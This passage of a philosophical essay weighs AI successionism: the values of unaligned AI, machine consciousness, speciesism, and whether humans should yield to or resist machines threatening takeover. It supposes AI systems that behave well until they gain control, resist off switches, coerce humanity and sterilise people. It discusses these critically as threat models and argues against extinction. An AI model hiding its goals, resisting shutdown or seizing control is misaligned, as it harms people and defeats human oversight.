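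This argument makes it plausible that some unaligned successors would be good, and if there are some, there may be many. But the successors in it evolved in families and societies under much the same conditions as humans did, so it is better evidence about aliens like us than about a system that a company trains to write software. One reader also objected that predicting what simulated aliens would do might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

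Christiano treats a good unaligned successor as a backup plan. He prefers an aligned AI because it would give people more time to think, and they could still decide later to fill the universe with unfamiliar kinds of minds.

### Soares on why good values aren't automatic

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that he would also count it as a win if the future were full of artificial or alien minds having fun in ways he struggled to understand. He does not want to make machines share his taste for vanilla ice cream. But he expects AI to make the future bleak, with no fun or wonder of any kind.

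His reason is that people's concern for others is itself one of their values. Some human desires are selfish, such as wanting vanilla ice cream, and others are generous, such as wanting alien creatures to get what they want. The generous desires extend to everyone, but not everyone shares them. We may wish an ant queen well, for example, but she doesn't wish us well in return. He writes of this generous hope that "it's written in our hearts; it's not written in the stars." He concludes that if we want an AI to have it, we have to find out how to put it there.

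This explains how someone can have no prejudice against machines and still expect an uncontrolled one to produce nothing worthwhile. *Open-ended ethics of phenomena (a desiderata with universal morality)* quotes a similar forecast from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute. He expects an unaligned superintelligence to leave "mostly lifeless paperclips, or stuff worth that little", even when judged from a viewpoint that embraces diversity.

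Machine successors wouldn't necessarily have what matters just because they were more intelligent. A machine could understand perfectly why people value friendship and still have no interest in it, much as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. Being conscious wouldn't be enough either. If a conscious machine wanted to fill space with factories and didn't care whether anyone in them was happy, happy lives would exist only by luck.

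Soares says he is stating his position more than arguing for it, and his post drew many objections. Christiano replied that it didn't engage with the best version of the opposing view, which he associated with Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton. As he describes it, this view accepts that humans and machines probably want different things and that humans would do better if their own wishes prevailed. But it holds that our ancestors' values also gave way to ours, and that we shouldn't keep machines as slaves forever to prevent another such change. In his account, paperclips make the view look foolish only because they are dull, and a real AI might want something complicated and interesting.

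Other readers suggested ways machines could acquire generous values without anyone planning it. People may have become kind partly because they evolved in groups where helping others also benefited the helper. Developers might get a similar result by training many AIs together in situations that reward cooperation. Another reader thought any mind that reflected for long enough might come to value good experiences for everyone, though nobody has observed a mind doing so from a starting point very different from a human's.

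*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* calls the usual picture of an unaligned AI, with alien or random desires, a stereotype. Its author ran an informal Twitter poll, which suggested that this picture strongly influences people who expect unaligned futures to have little value. The poll helps explain why people believe the picture but doesn't show whether it is true. Still, the criticism weakens any argument that treats an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. Developers train models on human writing and then reward them for work that people want, and both could leave traces of human concerns.

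Soares is right that machines are not guaranteed to have good values. But whether such values are rare depends on what training produces, which neither he nor his critics could measure. Recommending extinction requires much more than a possibility that the machines will turn out well.

The dispute can also make the future sound like a competition over what fills the universe. *Being nicer than Clippy* criticises a tendency to imagine that AIs want to cover it with paperclips and humans want to cover it with "Fun". An AI that murdered everyone would have done something terrible even if it then filled the galaxy with art and jokes.

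### How anyone could tell

Observers could tell relatively easily whether machines did science or made music without being asked. Their values would be harder to check, since a machine that wanted control would have a reason to behave well until it had control. Consciousness might be the hardest to check, because a machine could behave exactly as a conscious being would without feeling anything.

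Our sympathy is a poor guide to whether machines have minds that matter. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* points out that people attribute minds too readily, seeing faces in natural objects and rich inner lives in stick figures. Christiano worries that companies will make AIs that are extremely good at winning sympathy. People might then build something like an automated PepsiCo that seemed more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted its inner life would look like a monster. He also recognises the opposite danger, since people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved their compassion.

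Research hasn't settled whether machines can be conscious. Bennett's 2025 doctoral thesis in computer science links intelligence to consciousness and sets out how to build a conscious machine. If the link is right, it is encouraging for successionists, but the argument is theoretical and there is no agreed test for it. Scientists also disagree about how consciousness arises in people. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of two leading theories, reported an experiment in *Nature* with 256 participants, and the results conflicted with important predictions of both theories. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the internal pattern for a particular concept in language models and asked them whether they noticed anything. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests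 a limited and unreliable ability to monitor themselves, which a system might have without feeling anything. In a survey of 582 AI researchers that Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published in 2025, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. These are opinions about whether any such system will exist, which is more likely than that the machines replacing humanity will all be conscious.

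### What a 10% chance would justify

Someone who favours replacement could reply that certainty isn't necessary. Let a future with humans be worth 1, and suppose that a successor world would be worth 10 if its minds were conscious and 0 if they weren't. The expected value of a gamble is the value of each result multiplied by its probability, added together. If *p* is the chance that the successors are conscious, replacement has an expected value of

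10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*.

This is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above 10%. At 20%, replacement is worth 2, twice as much as survival, although it has an 80% chance of destroying everything of value.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the successor world could be worth 10 times as much as ours. If it could be worth 1,000 times as much, a chance of consciousness just above 0.1% would be enough. An advocate could therefore justify replacement with almost no evidence by imagining better machines. That is a good reason to distrust the method when the imagined benefits are huge and nobody can check them.

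People who dislike risk will want better odds. One way to represent this is to take the square root of each value before averaging, which makes the gain from 1 to 10 smaller relative to the gain from 0 to 1. Replacement is then better only if *p*√10 is greater than 1, which requires a chance above about 32%.

| Value of the successor world if its minds are conscious | Chance needed on expected value alone | Chance needed with the square-root adjustment |
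|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Caution seems reasonable because humanity could take this gamble only once, and if it lost there would be nobody to try again. The square root is only one of many ways to express that caution. Someone who strictly maximises expected value would object that these numbers already measure how good each world is and need no adjustment. But maximising expected value is most attractive for gambles that people can repeat, because the wins eventually make up for the losses.

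The example also favors replacement, because the only risk it includes is that the machines lack consciousness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines are conscious. If they are, there is a 60% chance their lives are good, making their world worth 10, and a 40% chance they are miserable, making it worth −10. Replacement is then worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 1, no better than survival, even though the chance of consciousness is five times the original threshold. Replacement by unconscious machines could also have negative value if they spread through space and prevented alien life from flourishing there.

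Humans could reduce the danger of losing all conscious life by sharing resources with machines. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, and that humans would produce 1 unit of value with all the resources, while conscious machines would produce 10. If humans keep a tenth of the resources and the machines have a 20% chance of being conscious, the expected value is 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 = 1.9, compared with 2 for complete replacement. Sharing would lower the expected value by 5%, but people could be sure that some conscious life would continue.

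Waiting could be better still. Suppose research would eventually reveal for certain whether the machines were conscious, and people would replace themselves only if they were. At the same 20% chance, waiting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, because humanity survives if the machines are not conscious. Even a century's delay for research would use up only 0.001% of the ten million years that Sagan considered, if humanity's successors could last that long.

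Imperfect evidence can still improve the decision. If a test would pass 90% of conscious machines and 20% of unconscious ones, a pass would raise a 20% chance of consciousness to about 53%, and a failure would lower it to about 3%. If people went ahead only after a pass, the expected value would be 0.18 × 10 + 0.66 × 1 = 2.46, compared with 2 if they acted immediately.

Some philosophers think no useful test is possible. If they are right, waiting has no such advantage, and someone who relied on expected value alone would go ahead at 20%, while someone who used the square-root adjustment would not.

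Machines might also take over before the research is finished. If that would leave nothing of value, then even with the perfect test, waiting is better than immediate replacement only if the chance of losing everything first is below about 29%, because 2.8 × 0.71 is roughly 2. With the imperfect test, the limit is about 19%. People who think the danger is higher would still have a reason to slow the machines' development first, to gain time to find out whether these successors would have what matters.

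## Whether humans may put humanity first

If the research showed that the machines were conscious, kind and far happier than people, humans could no longer refuse to make way for them by citing the risk of a future without conscious beings. Some supporters of succession think prejudice would be the only remaining reason to refuse.

### The charge of speciesism

Google co-founder Larry Page is the best-known person to have made this accusation. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he argued that digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. When someone objected, Page accused that person of "speciesism", meaning treating life forms as inferior just because they are based on silicon instead of carbon. The physicist Max Tegmark, who described the exchange in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, identified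 the objector as Elon Musk. Neither account comes from Page, who may have put the point more carefully.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous by using it to criticise how people treat animals. The argument behind it is short:

1. Treating two beings differently requires a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Species, like race, is not a morally relevant difference in itself.
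3. So we may not favour humans over machines merely because they are human.

The second premise is most convincing when applied to pain. If a burn hurts a dog as much as it would hurt a child, it doesn't matter that the dog isn't human. If a machine could feel the same pain, it wouldn't matter that the machine was made of silicon either.

But even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that humans should give way. If a machine's interests count equally with a person's, then both have a claim to a place in the world. To conclude that machines should replace humans, Page's side needs another premise, such as that resources should go to whoever can get the most out of them.

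### Why Williams rejected the comparison with racism

Bernard Williams (2008), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends the habit of giving humans special consideration. He distinguishes being important to the universe from being important to someone, and thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. People who rescue a stranger before a cat needn't believe that humans matter more to the universe. Humans matter more to them because they are human themselves. If Williams is right, "the point of view of the universe" doesn't exist, so Sutton can't appeal to it to support succession.

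Williams then observes that, in practice, few racists have offered "he's black" as a complete reason for anything. They either discriminated without explanation or, when pressed for one, made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" needs no such support. Rescuers who hear that people are inside a burning building don't ask how intelligent those people are before sending help. Williams admits that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice in favor of humans goes.

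Williams also asks why the abilities his critics favor should count when being human doesn't. Singer, for example, thinks killing is more serious when the victim has abilities such as self-awareness and rationality. If these abilities count because we value them, then being human should count too, because we also value that. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, his critics are again relying on the cosmic point of view.

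This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks intelligence should decide who inherits the Earth. It is weaker against an appeal to suffering, because pain is bad from the point of view of the creature that feels it. Williams's argument therefore permits special concern for humans but not indifference to machines. He thought sympathy for animals was part of a humane outlook.

Loyalty to humans needn't depend on what they are made of, either. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Savulescu, who imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species membership doesn't matter. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks we would still regard these people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chemistry or genes. If so, machines that had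 grown up in human families might one day belong to the "us" we are loyal to, though a superintelligence that a company had switched on last month probably wouldn't.

### The visitors who know better

Williams tests this loyalty by imagining visitors from space. If they came to destroy us, people would defend themselves, and few would find the case difficult. So he makes the visitors benevolent, reasonable, and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, and they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate with them, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity".

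He then supposes that the visitors study our history and conclude that nobody can reform us, and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams doesn't claim that wise visitors would have to reach this conclusion, but he argues that humans who believe ethics must never favour a species might have to agree with it. If they felt reluctant, they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left to ask.

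Dietrich would apparently side with the visitors, since his case for machine successors also depends on the claim that humans can't improve enough. Williams would side with the humans, because he considers loyalty to one's species a real ethical idea, like a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We rarely have to state it, because no other creature on Earth can argue for its own kind. He also points out that even if humans and visitors shared all their moral principles, they might be too different to live together. The best arrangement might then be a promise to leave each other alone.

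Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever conclude that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the case, he thought we should reject the instinct to back our own species, just as we should refuse to back our country when it is in the wrong.

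Singer is right that belonging to a side doesn't justify whatever the side does. A soldier in an invading army could put Williams's question to a comrade who refused to shoot civilians. But in Singer's example, human survival leads to great injustice and misery, whereas Shiller's machines would merely be happier than we are. Someone can give up a loyalty that causes terrible harm and still deny that humanity has a duty to die out so that happier beings can exist.

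Williams and Singer also disagree about the impartial standpoint. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an observer who takes in everyone's experiences equally. Williams thinks anyone who took in all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in the happiness too, and would want to annihilate the planet only if the suffering outweighed the happiness. Grau doubts that any amount of pleasure could console someone who felt every torture at once. He may be right, but someone can be too distressed to think clearly, so the observer's horror wouldn't show that the world was bad on balance.

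In *Our Fellow Creatures*, Jeff McMahan (2005) argues against the idea that being human can raise a creature's moral status. He defends "moral individualism", roughly the view that how we may treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on those of its group. He rejects, for example, the argument that all humans have a higher status than any animal because higher mental abilities are part of human nature, even though some humans lack them. By the same reasoning, if a particular machine could think and feel as we do, the fact that most machines can't would not lower its status.

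McMahan allows that sharing a species might justify a little partiality, as family ties do. But he thinks it could hardly matter more than sharing a race, which is a similar biological relation. In *The ethics of killing*, he also worries that partiality for our species may make us less sensitive to the lives of other creatures, much as people often strengthen national solidarity by contrasting an idealised picture of themselves with outsiders.

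The comparison with race works only if the bond between humans is purely biological. In *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, Qi treats belonging to the same species as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone a fellow human can imply that we should help her. Qi defends a "mitigated speciesism", on which we have special obligations to other humans but needn't always put their interests before the comparable interests of animals. This position allows a rescuer to save a person before a machine that would suffer equally, but it wouldn't allow her to torture the machine to spare the person a headache.

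### A people asked to make way

Arguments about species can be hard to judge because nobody has met a species superior to ours. It helps to imagine two groups of humans instead. A million people live on an island, with their own language and customs. Their neighbours on the mainland are healthier, kinder and better governed, and could raise ten happy children on the land that now supports one islander. They politely ask the islanders to have no more children and leave the island to them.

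Most people would think the islanders are entitled to refuse without first proving that their songs are better or their children happier. If the mainlanders called them prejudiced, the islanders could reply that they had never claimed to be superior and only want their people to continue.

The islanders' rights over their bodies and their home also explain this verdict, and even an islander who cared nothing for her people could invoke them. Loyalty explains why many islanders would want to use those rights, and why some would feel that accepting the offer betrayed their parents. Someone who rejects Williams's view of loyalty can therefore still agree that humans may refuse to make way. The machines' case is also weaker than the mainlanders' in one respect, because Shiller wants people to make room for beings who don't exist yet.

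The island example also shows that loyalty has limits. Suppose the mainlanders were refugees whose own country had flooded, and half the island was empty. Loyalty to their own people wouldn't justify the islanders in keeping the whole island. In the same way, loyalty might justify humans in keeping a home and a future, but not in claiming the whole solar system while conscious machines went without energy. It would be an even worse excuse for taking what belongs to others, as settlers did when they drove other peoples off their land in the name of their own nation.

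Williams remarks that critically minded people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups and to favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones, but he leaves open why. One likely reason is that weak groups use solidarity mainly to protect themselves, while strong groups can use it to dominate others. Humans can now switch machines off, copy them and sell them, so if any are conscious, they have good reason to fear human solidarity. If machines became far stronger than people, humans would be more like the islanders.

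### The comparison with eugenics

Governments have used force to stop people they considered inferior from having children. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compares twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted some human groups to dominate others, with technologists who want a new species to take over. Torres calls the plan "digital eugenics" when it eliminates biology altogether, either by uploading people or by replacing them with separate AIs. As an example of the attitude, Torres cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets AI workers who believe it would be good to wipe people out. He says some of them don't want a "bio baby" because they worry it would attach them to the biological world.

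Like the eugenicists, successionists rank kinds of beings by quality and conclude that the lower kind should stop reproducing. The history of eugenics gives good reason to distrust such rankings. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them poor or disabled. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck in 1927 for being "feeble-minded", with the Supreme Court's approval, though later evidence suggested that her intelligence was ordinary. The officials who judged people unfit were confident in their judgements and had little to lose if they were wrong.

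The worst features of that history were force and contempt for particular groups. Shiller rejects force, and his proposal applies to everyone, including himself. Making judgments about better lives doesn't by itself make an idea as bad as compulsory sterilisation, since parents who screen embryos for a painful disease make such judgments too. The comparison applies more strongly to Page's reported view than to Shiller's, because Page wanted digital minds to be free whether or not other people agreed to the result. Truthdig makes a similar criticism of the accelerationist view, which is compatible with a violent takeover.

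Torres also applies the term "digital eugenics" widely, to both Sam Altman and Yudkowsky. Altman has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, so he presumably hopes to survive. Yudkowsky has said that he would ultimately accept the sacrifice of all humanity if it were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun. But he expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to produce nothing like that, and he campaigns against building one. The label is useful as a warning about who does the ranking and on what evidence, but it doesn't establish whether a particular successor would be better than us, or whether humans would have to make way if it were.

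### Whether better beings have stronger claims

The islanders and the mainlanders are equals in that they are all persons. The case might be different if machines stood as far above us as we stand above mice.

The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the best-known example of a being with overwhelming claims, the "utility monster", in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It gains more well-being from whatever it takes than its victims lose. Maximizing total well-being usually favours sharing, because a second loaf of bread does a person less good than the first, but the monster's gains don't diminish as it takes more. Suppose a machine would gain 401 billion units of well-being by taking everything, and eight billion people would lose 50 units each, or 400 billion in total. Someone who cares only about the total must let the machine take it all. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are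 a version of the monster that engineers might build.

Nozick meant the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. He held that people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even to increase total well-being. On a strict utilitarian view, forcible displacement would be right whenever the machines gained more than humans lost, including through fear and violence, but on Nozick's view the size of the gain wouldn't make it permissible. Parfit doubted that anyone could really imagine a life millions of times better than ours, which makes it hard to trust our reaction to the example. But a crowd of happy digital minds, which is easier to imagine, could make the same demands as a single monster.

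Rights might not protect us from beings higher than ourselves. Nozick noted that ordinary morality forbids sacrificing one person for another but leaves open whether a person may be sacrificed for a higher being. He also argued, as Williams recalls, that if we may eat animals because they are less intelligent than we are, then visitors equally far above us could claim the right to eat us. Williams replied that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far it falls below us. By that standard, an animal may understand too little to count as a person, while we would understand enough however intelligent the visitors were.

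The philosopher Allen Buchanan developed a view of this kind in 2009, when writing about people who might enhance their minds. He argued that moral status has a threshold, so anyone who can respond to moral reasons and answer for their actions is a person, and all persons have equal status, however capable some become. He doubted that anyone had described an ability that would give a being a higher status than persons have.

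On this view, forcible displacement would wrong humans even if the machines were wiser and happier, just as it would be wrong to take a healthy man's organs to save a genius. Humans would also have to respect machines that were persons. But equal moral status wouldn't guarantee equal power. Buchanan recognised that enhanced people might organise society around abilities that others lacked. Unenhanced people could then lose some of their rights, just as children matter as much as adults but can't sign contracts. Machines might likewise respect humans' moral status and still disempower them by treating them as wards. The threshold also leaves out babies and people with advanced dementia unless something else protects them, and the obvious candidate is that they are human.

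Savulescu takes the opposite view. As Grau reports, he regards moral status as a matter of degree and accepts that smarter people have more of a right to live. He says we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". He still thinks self-interest could justify a human in resisting an attack by a superior being. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether an impartial morality could approve of the resistance, and self-interest can justify abandoning almost any duty.

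Another view is that moral status rises in large steps, so that all humans are equal but some future being could rank above us. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that our failure to imagine such a being is weak evidence that none could exist, since a mouse can't imagine what gives a person her status. He concluded that we should avoid creating beings of higher status, because they might be entitled to sacrifice us for their own benefit. If Agar is right about status, machines might one day be permitted to clear humans off the land roughly as farmers clear away animals. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to say that higher status doesn't permit everything, and should probably also reconsider how humans treat animals.

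Buchanan's view seems better supported, at least for beings who can understand what others are doing to them and object to it. Unlike a mouse facing a farmer, humans could tell a superintelligence that its plan was unjust, and it would owe them an answer. Even if it were far more intelligent than the people it displaced, they would still have their own lives to lose.

### Bias on both sides

Each side explains the other's view psychologically. Shiller attributes much of our attachment to humanity to bias. Guillaume Verdon, quoted in Truthdig, says that genes make us favor our in-groups, from family to tribe to nation to "team human". He adds that someone who cares only about their own team is not guaranteed to always win.

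Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers a similar explanation of successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics is the study of why some ideas spread better than others, whether or not they are true. Kulveit suggests that ideas can spread by relieving cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as good. Other people feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, or have learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. They may also want to be on the winning side.

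Successionism relieves all these tensions by recasting the disaster as a triumph and the engineer as its hero. Kulveit expects the view to grow out of existing attitudes, such as disgust at human cruelty, the idea that AIs are our children, and the belief that progress is inevitable. AI systems might also help spread it. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and forms a bond with its user may get more protection, although companies have a reason to train their products to deny being conscious.

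This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations and general psychology, not with a study of who comes to hold the view. Such a study could check whether engineers who worry most about their work are more likely to become successionists. Some successionists may never have felt the fear that the idea is supposed to relieve. One can also easily tell a similar story about people who expect AI to kill everyone. They might enjoy knowing a terrible secret, or feel relieved that a hopeless situation can't be their fault.

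Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. A car salesman on commission has a motive to call every car reliable, so his word is weak evidence. But the car may still be reliable, and a mechanic can check. Likewise, suppose 60% of AI engineers would accept successionism if it were true and 50% would accept it if it were false. Learning that one of them accepts it should then raise the odds that it is true by a factor of only 1.2. The engineer's arguments could be much stronger evidence, and other people can examine them without knowing anything about the engineer's feelings.

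Kulveit recognises this difference and puts objections to successionism itself, which don't depend on anyone's motives, in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be good, then use it to support the much bolder claim that the kind we will get by default is good. Another is that humans could become much wiser before deciding whether to hand anything over.

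Explaining where loyalty to humanity came from threatens it even less. Evolution probably gave parents a strong love for their children because loved children were more likely to survive. A mother who learns this hasn't discovered a mistake, because her love never depended on believing that her son was better than other children. Loyalty to humanity can survive in the same way if it doesn't depend on believing that humans rank highest in the universe.

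Putting humanity first can still lead people into false beliefs about machines. Slave owners had a motive to believe that the people they owned felt less pain than their owners, and many did believe it. People who own useful machines will have a similar motive to doubt that a machine can suffer, and they can check that doubt only by examining evidence about the machine.

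## Whether to yield or resist under threat

Humans may be entitled to keep their place but too weak to hold it. Suppose machines announce that humanity must have no more children. If people comply, the machines will look after them until the last one dies. If people resist and lose, the machines will take everything by force. An agreement made under such a threat would give the machines no right to the Earth, but people would still have to decide whether to comply.

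### Weighing the two responses

Let *S* be the value of keeping humanity's place, including through coexistence, *G* the value of a graceful ending, *F* the value of a forcible one, and *p* the chance that resistance succeeds. Yielding is worth *G*. Resisting brings *S* with probability *p* and *F* otherwise, so it is the better choice if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *G*,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*G* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

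If *S* = 100, *G* = 10 and *F* = 0, people should resist whenever they have more than a 10% chance of success. The numbers in this section are illustrative, not estimates.

The threshold is the distance from *F* to *G* divided by the distance from *F* to *S*. Someone who thinks a gentle ending is a tenth of the way from the worst outcome to the best should resist if the chance of winning is above 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if *G* is 50, and to 99% if *G* is 99. The people most willing to yield are therefore those who see little loss in a gentle ending, whatever they think of humanity's chances. Pro-extinctionists, who rank *G* above *S*, would yield even if they were sure to win.

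At the other extreme, someone who expects humanity to have a vast and wonderful future might set *S* at a million. Their threshold would be 0.001%, so they would resist at odds of one in 50,000. That conclusion deserves as much distrust as the proposal to replace humanity on a tiny chance of immensely happy machines, for the same reason.

The simple version also assumes that machines keep their promises and that a failed revolt costs nothing extra. Let *q* be the chance that people who yield really get the gentle treatment. If they don't, they suffer a forcible ending after all, worth 0. If they resist and lose, the machines may punish them, which could bring *F* down to −20. With *q* = 50%, yielding is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the threshold becomes

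(5 − (−20))/(100 − (−20)) = 25/120,

or about 21%.

| Chance that the machines keep their promise | Value of defeat after resisting | Value of yielding | Chance of success needed to justify resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 100% | −20 | 10 | 25% |
| 50% | −20 | 5 | 21% |
| 0% | −20 | 0 | 17% |

In these examples, the fear of making defeat worse matters more than doubts about the promise. Even people certain that the machines would betray them would need a 17% chance of success to justify fighting, because fighting and losing would be worse than being betrayed.

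### Why both sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that enemies don't agree on the result in advance. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that there is nearly always a deal both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose machines have an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, humans have a 20% chance, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war would leave machines with 70 and humans with 10, so both would do better with any division that gives machines between 70 and 90 and humans the rest.

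Fearon thinks rational enemies miss such deals for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, which Japan started and won, Russia's leaders didn't believe Japan would dare to attack them. Japan's army had much better intelligence, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its forces, and Japan could have spoiled its plan by revealing it.

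People would find *p* even harder to judge in a conflict with machines. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that nobody can convert an AI benchmark score into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many will keep thinking of machines as docile tools. Machines might exaggerate too, so a threat that sounds overwhelming could be partly a bluff.

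Goldstein limits his analysis to machines of roughly human power. He doesn't think bargaining models apply to much stronger machines, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. But that comparison fits less well if the machines ask for humanity's agreement, since people don't ask ants for anything. The machines may be asking because they would lose something in a fight, which gives people some bargaining power, or because they prefer not to hurt anyone, in which case refusing might be safer than it looks. They could also ask merely because compliance would save them a little trouble, so the request is only weak evidence that resistance could succeed.

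### The commitment problem

Fearon's other reason is that the two sides may find a good deal but be unable to commit to it. This is most likely when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans would have an even chance in a war today but only a 5% chance once the machines have grown stronger, and the winner gets one unit of resources a year for ten years. Fighting now would bring humans 5 units on average, minus their losses from the war. To keep the peace, the machines could offer humans everything for the first year. After that, the machines would have no reason to give humans more than humans could win by fighting, which is about 0.05 units a year. The deal is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 units, so humans do better by fighting if their losses from the war are less than 3.55 units.

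The machines needn't be cruel or deceitful for this to happen. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid war, but the weakening side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) gives a different reason for distrust. He imagines a man who says he is moving into your house and will kill you if you resist, but promises to be a peaceful housemate if you don't. His threat shows how little he cares about your interests, so you have little reason to trust his promise, and you will find it harder to resist once he is inside. Lang's reason depends on the man's character, while Fearon's would apply even to a fairly decent housemate who was growing stronger.

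A concession can change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory and more than 25,000 soldiers but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. Finland was helped by its forests, a harsh winter and a capable army, so the comparison doesn't prove that resisting is the better choice. But it shows that the stronger side's promises may be worth little once the weaker side has given up its means of enforcing them.

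A graceful extinction would be a far larger concession than giving up a few islands. Once the youngest people were sixty, they could hardly fight, and nobody could hold the machines to the original terms.

People sometimes solve this problem by moving in small steps and stopping if the other side cheats. Fearon's work on territory suggests that two states can avoid war if they can keep adjusting the balance between them with small transfers of land. Humanity might likewise reduce births gradually and demand proof of good treatment at each stage. But each stage would leave people with less to withhold, until they had nothing left. Fearon compares some conflicts to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet many more times doesn't make them safe, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later. Powell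 (2006) finds the same basic mechanism both in pre-emptive attacks like this one and in wars against a rising power.

Humans would also have trouble making a binding promise. They could agree to have no children, accept thirty years of excellent care, and then start having children again while the youngest adults were still fertile. Machines that foresaw this would have a reason to sterilise everyone at the start. That would guarantee the machines what they wanted, and humans would lose their most important remaining power, which is to refuse to stop having children.

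An outside enforcer could solve the problem, as a sheriff could for the gunslingers, but it would have to be at least as strong as the machines and have some reason to side with people. The rising side could also limit its own strength. Fearon notes that European states which gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' motive to attack. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities for much the same reason. People might prefer an off switch because it would let them enforce any promise, but accepting one would make a machine much weaker, and Goldstein expects machines to resist it. Without any such safeguard, *q* depends almost entirely on whether the machines want to keep their word.

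### Gaining time

Extinction can't be undone, which favours delay. Suppose yielding now is worth 10, but the threat might fade within ten years, perhaps because the machines were bluffing or because researchers found a way to restrain them. If it faded, humanity would keep its place, an outcome worth 100. If it didn't, people could still yield, though the machines might offer slightly worse terms, worth 8. Delay is then better than yielding now if the threat has more than about a 2% chance of fading, since (10 − 8)/(100 − 8) is roughly 0.022.

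The case for delay is weaker when the alternative is resisting now, because people might lose their ability to resist while they wait. If resistance has a 30% chance of success today, and success is worth 100 and defeat −20, resisting now is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16. If the chance of success will be only 5% in ten years, people who wait will probably have to yield unless the threat fades. Waiting is then better than resisting now only if the threat has more than about a 9% chance of fading.

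A lost war could also be irreversible if the machines killed everyone, so the argument for delay doesn't support rushing into battle. It most strongly supports looking for ways to slow the machines' growth without starting a war. Slowing their growth preserves the chance that resistance will succeed while people learn whether they need to resist.

### The people of Melos

A famous debate about yielding took place on the Greek island of Melos in 416 BC. According to Thucydides's *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, Athens and its allies sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers against the island, a Spartan colony that had refused to join the Athenian empire. The Athenian envoys would not discuss whether the invasion was just. They said that justice matters only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

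The Athenians offered to leave the Melians their city and land if they submitted and paid tribute. The Melians proposed to remain neutral instead. They argued that submitting would end all hope at once, while resisting left some, and they trusted in the gods, luck and Sparta. The Athenians warned them that hope is a dangerous comfort for people who have nothing else. Sparta sent no help, and the Melians surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and settled the island themselves.

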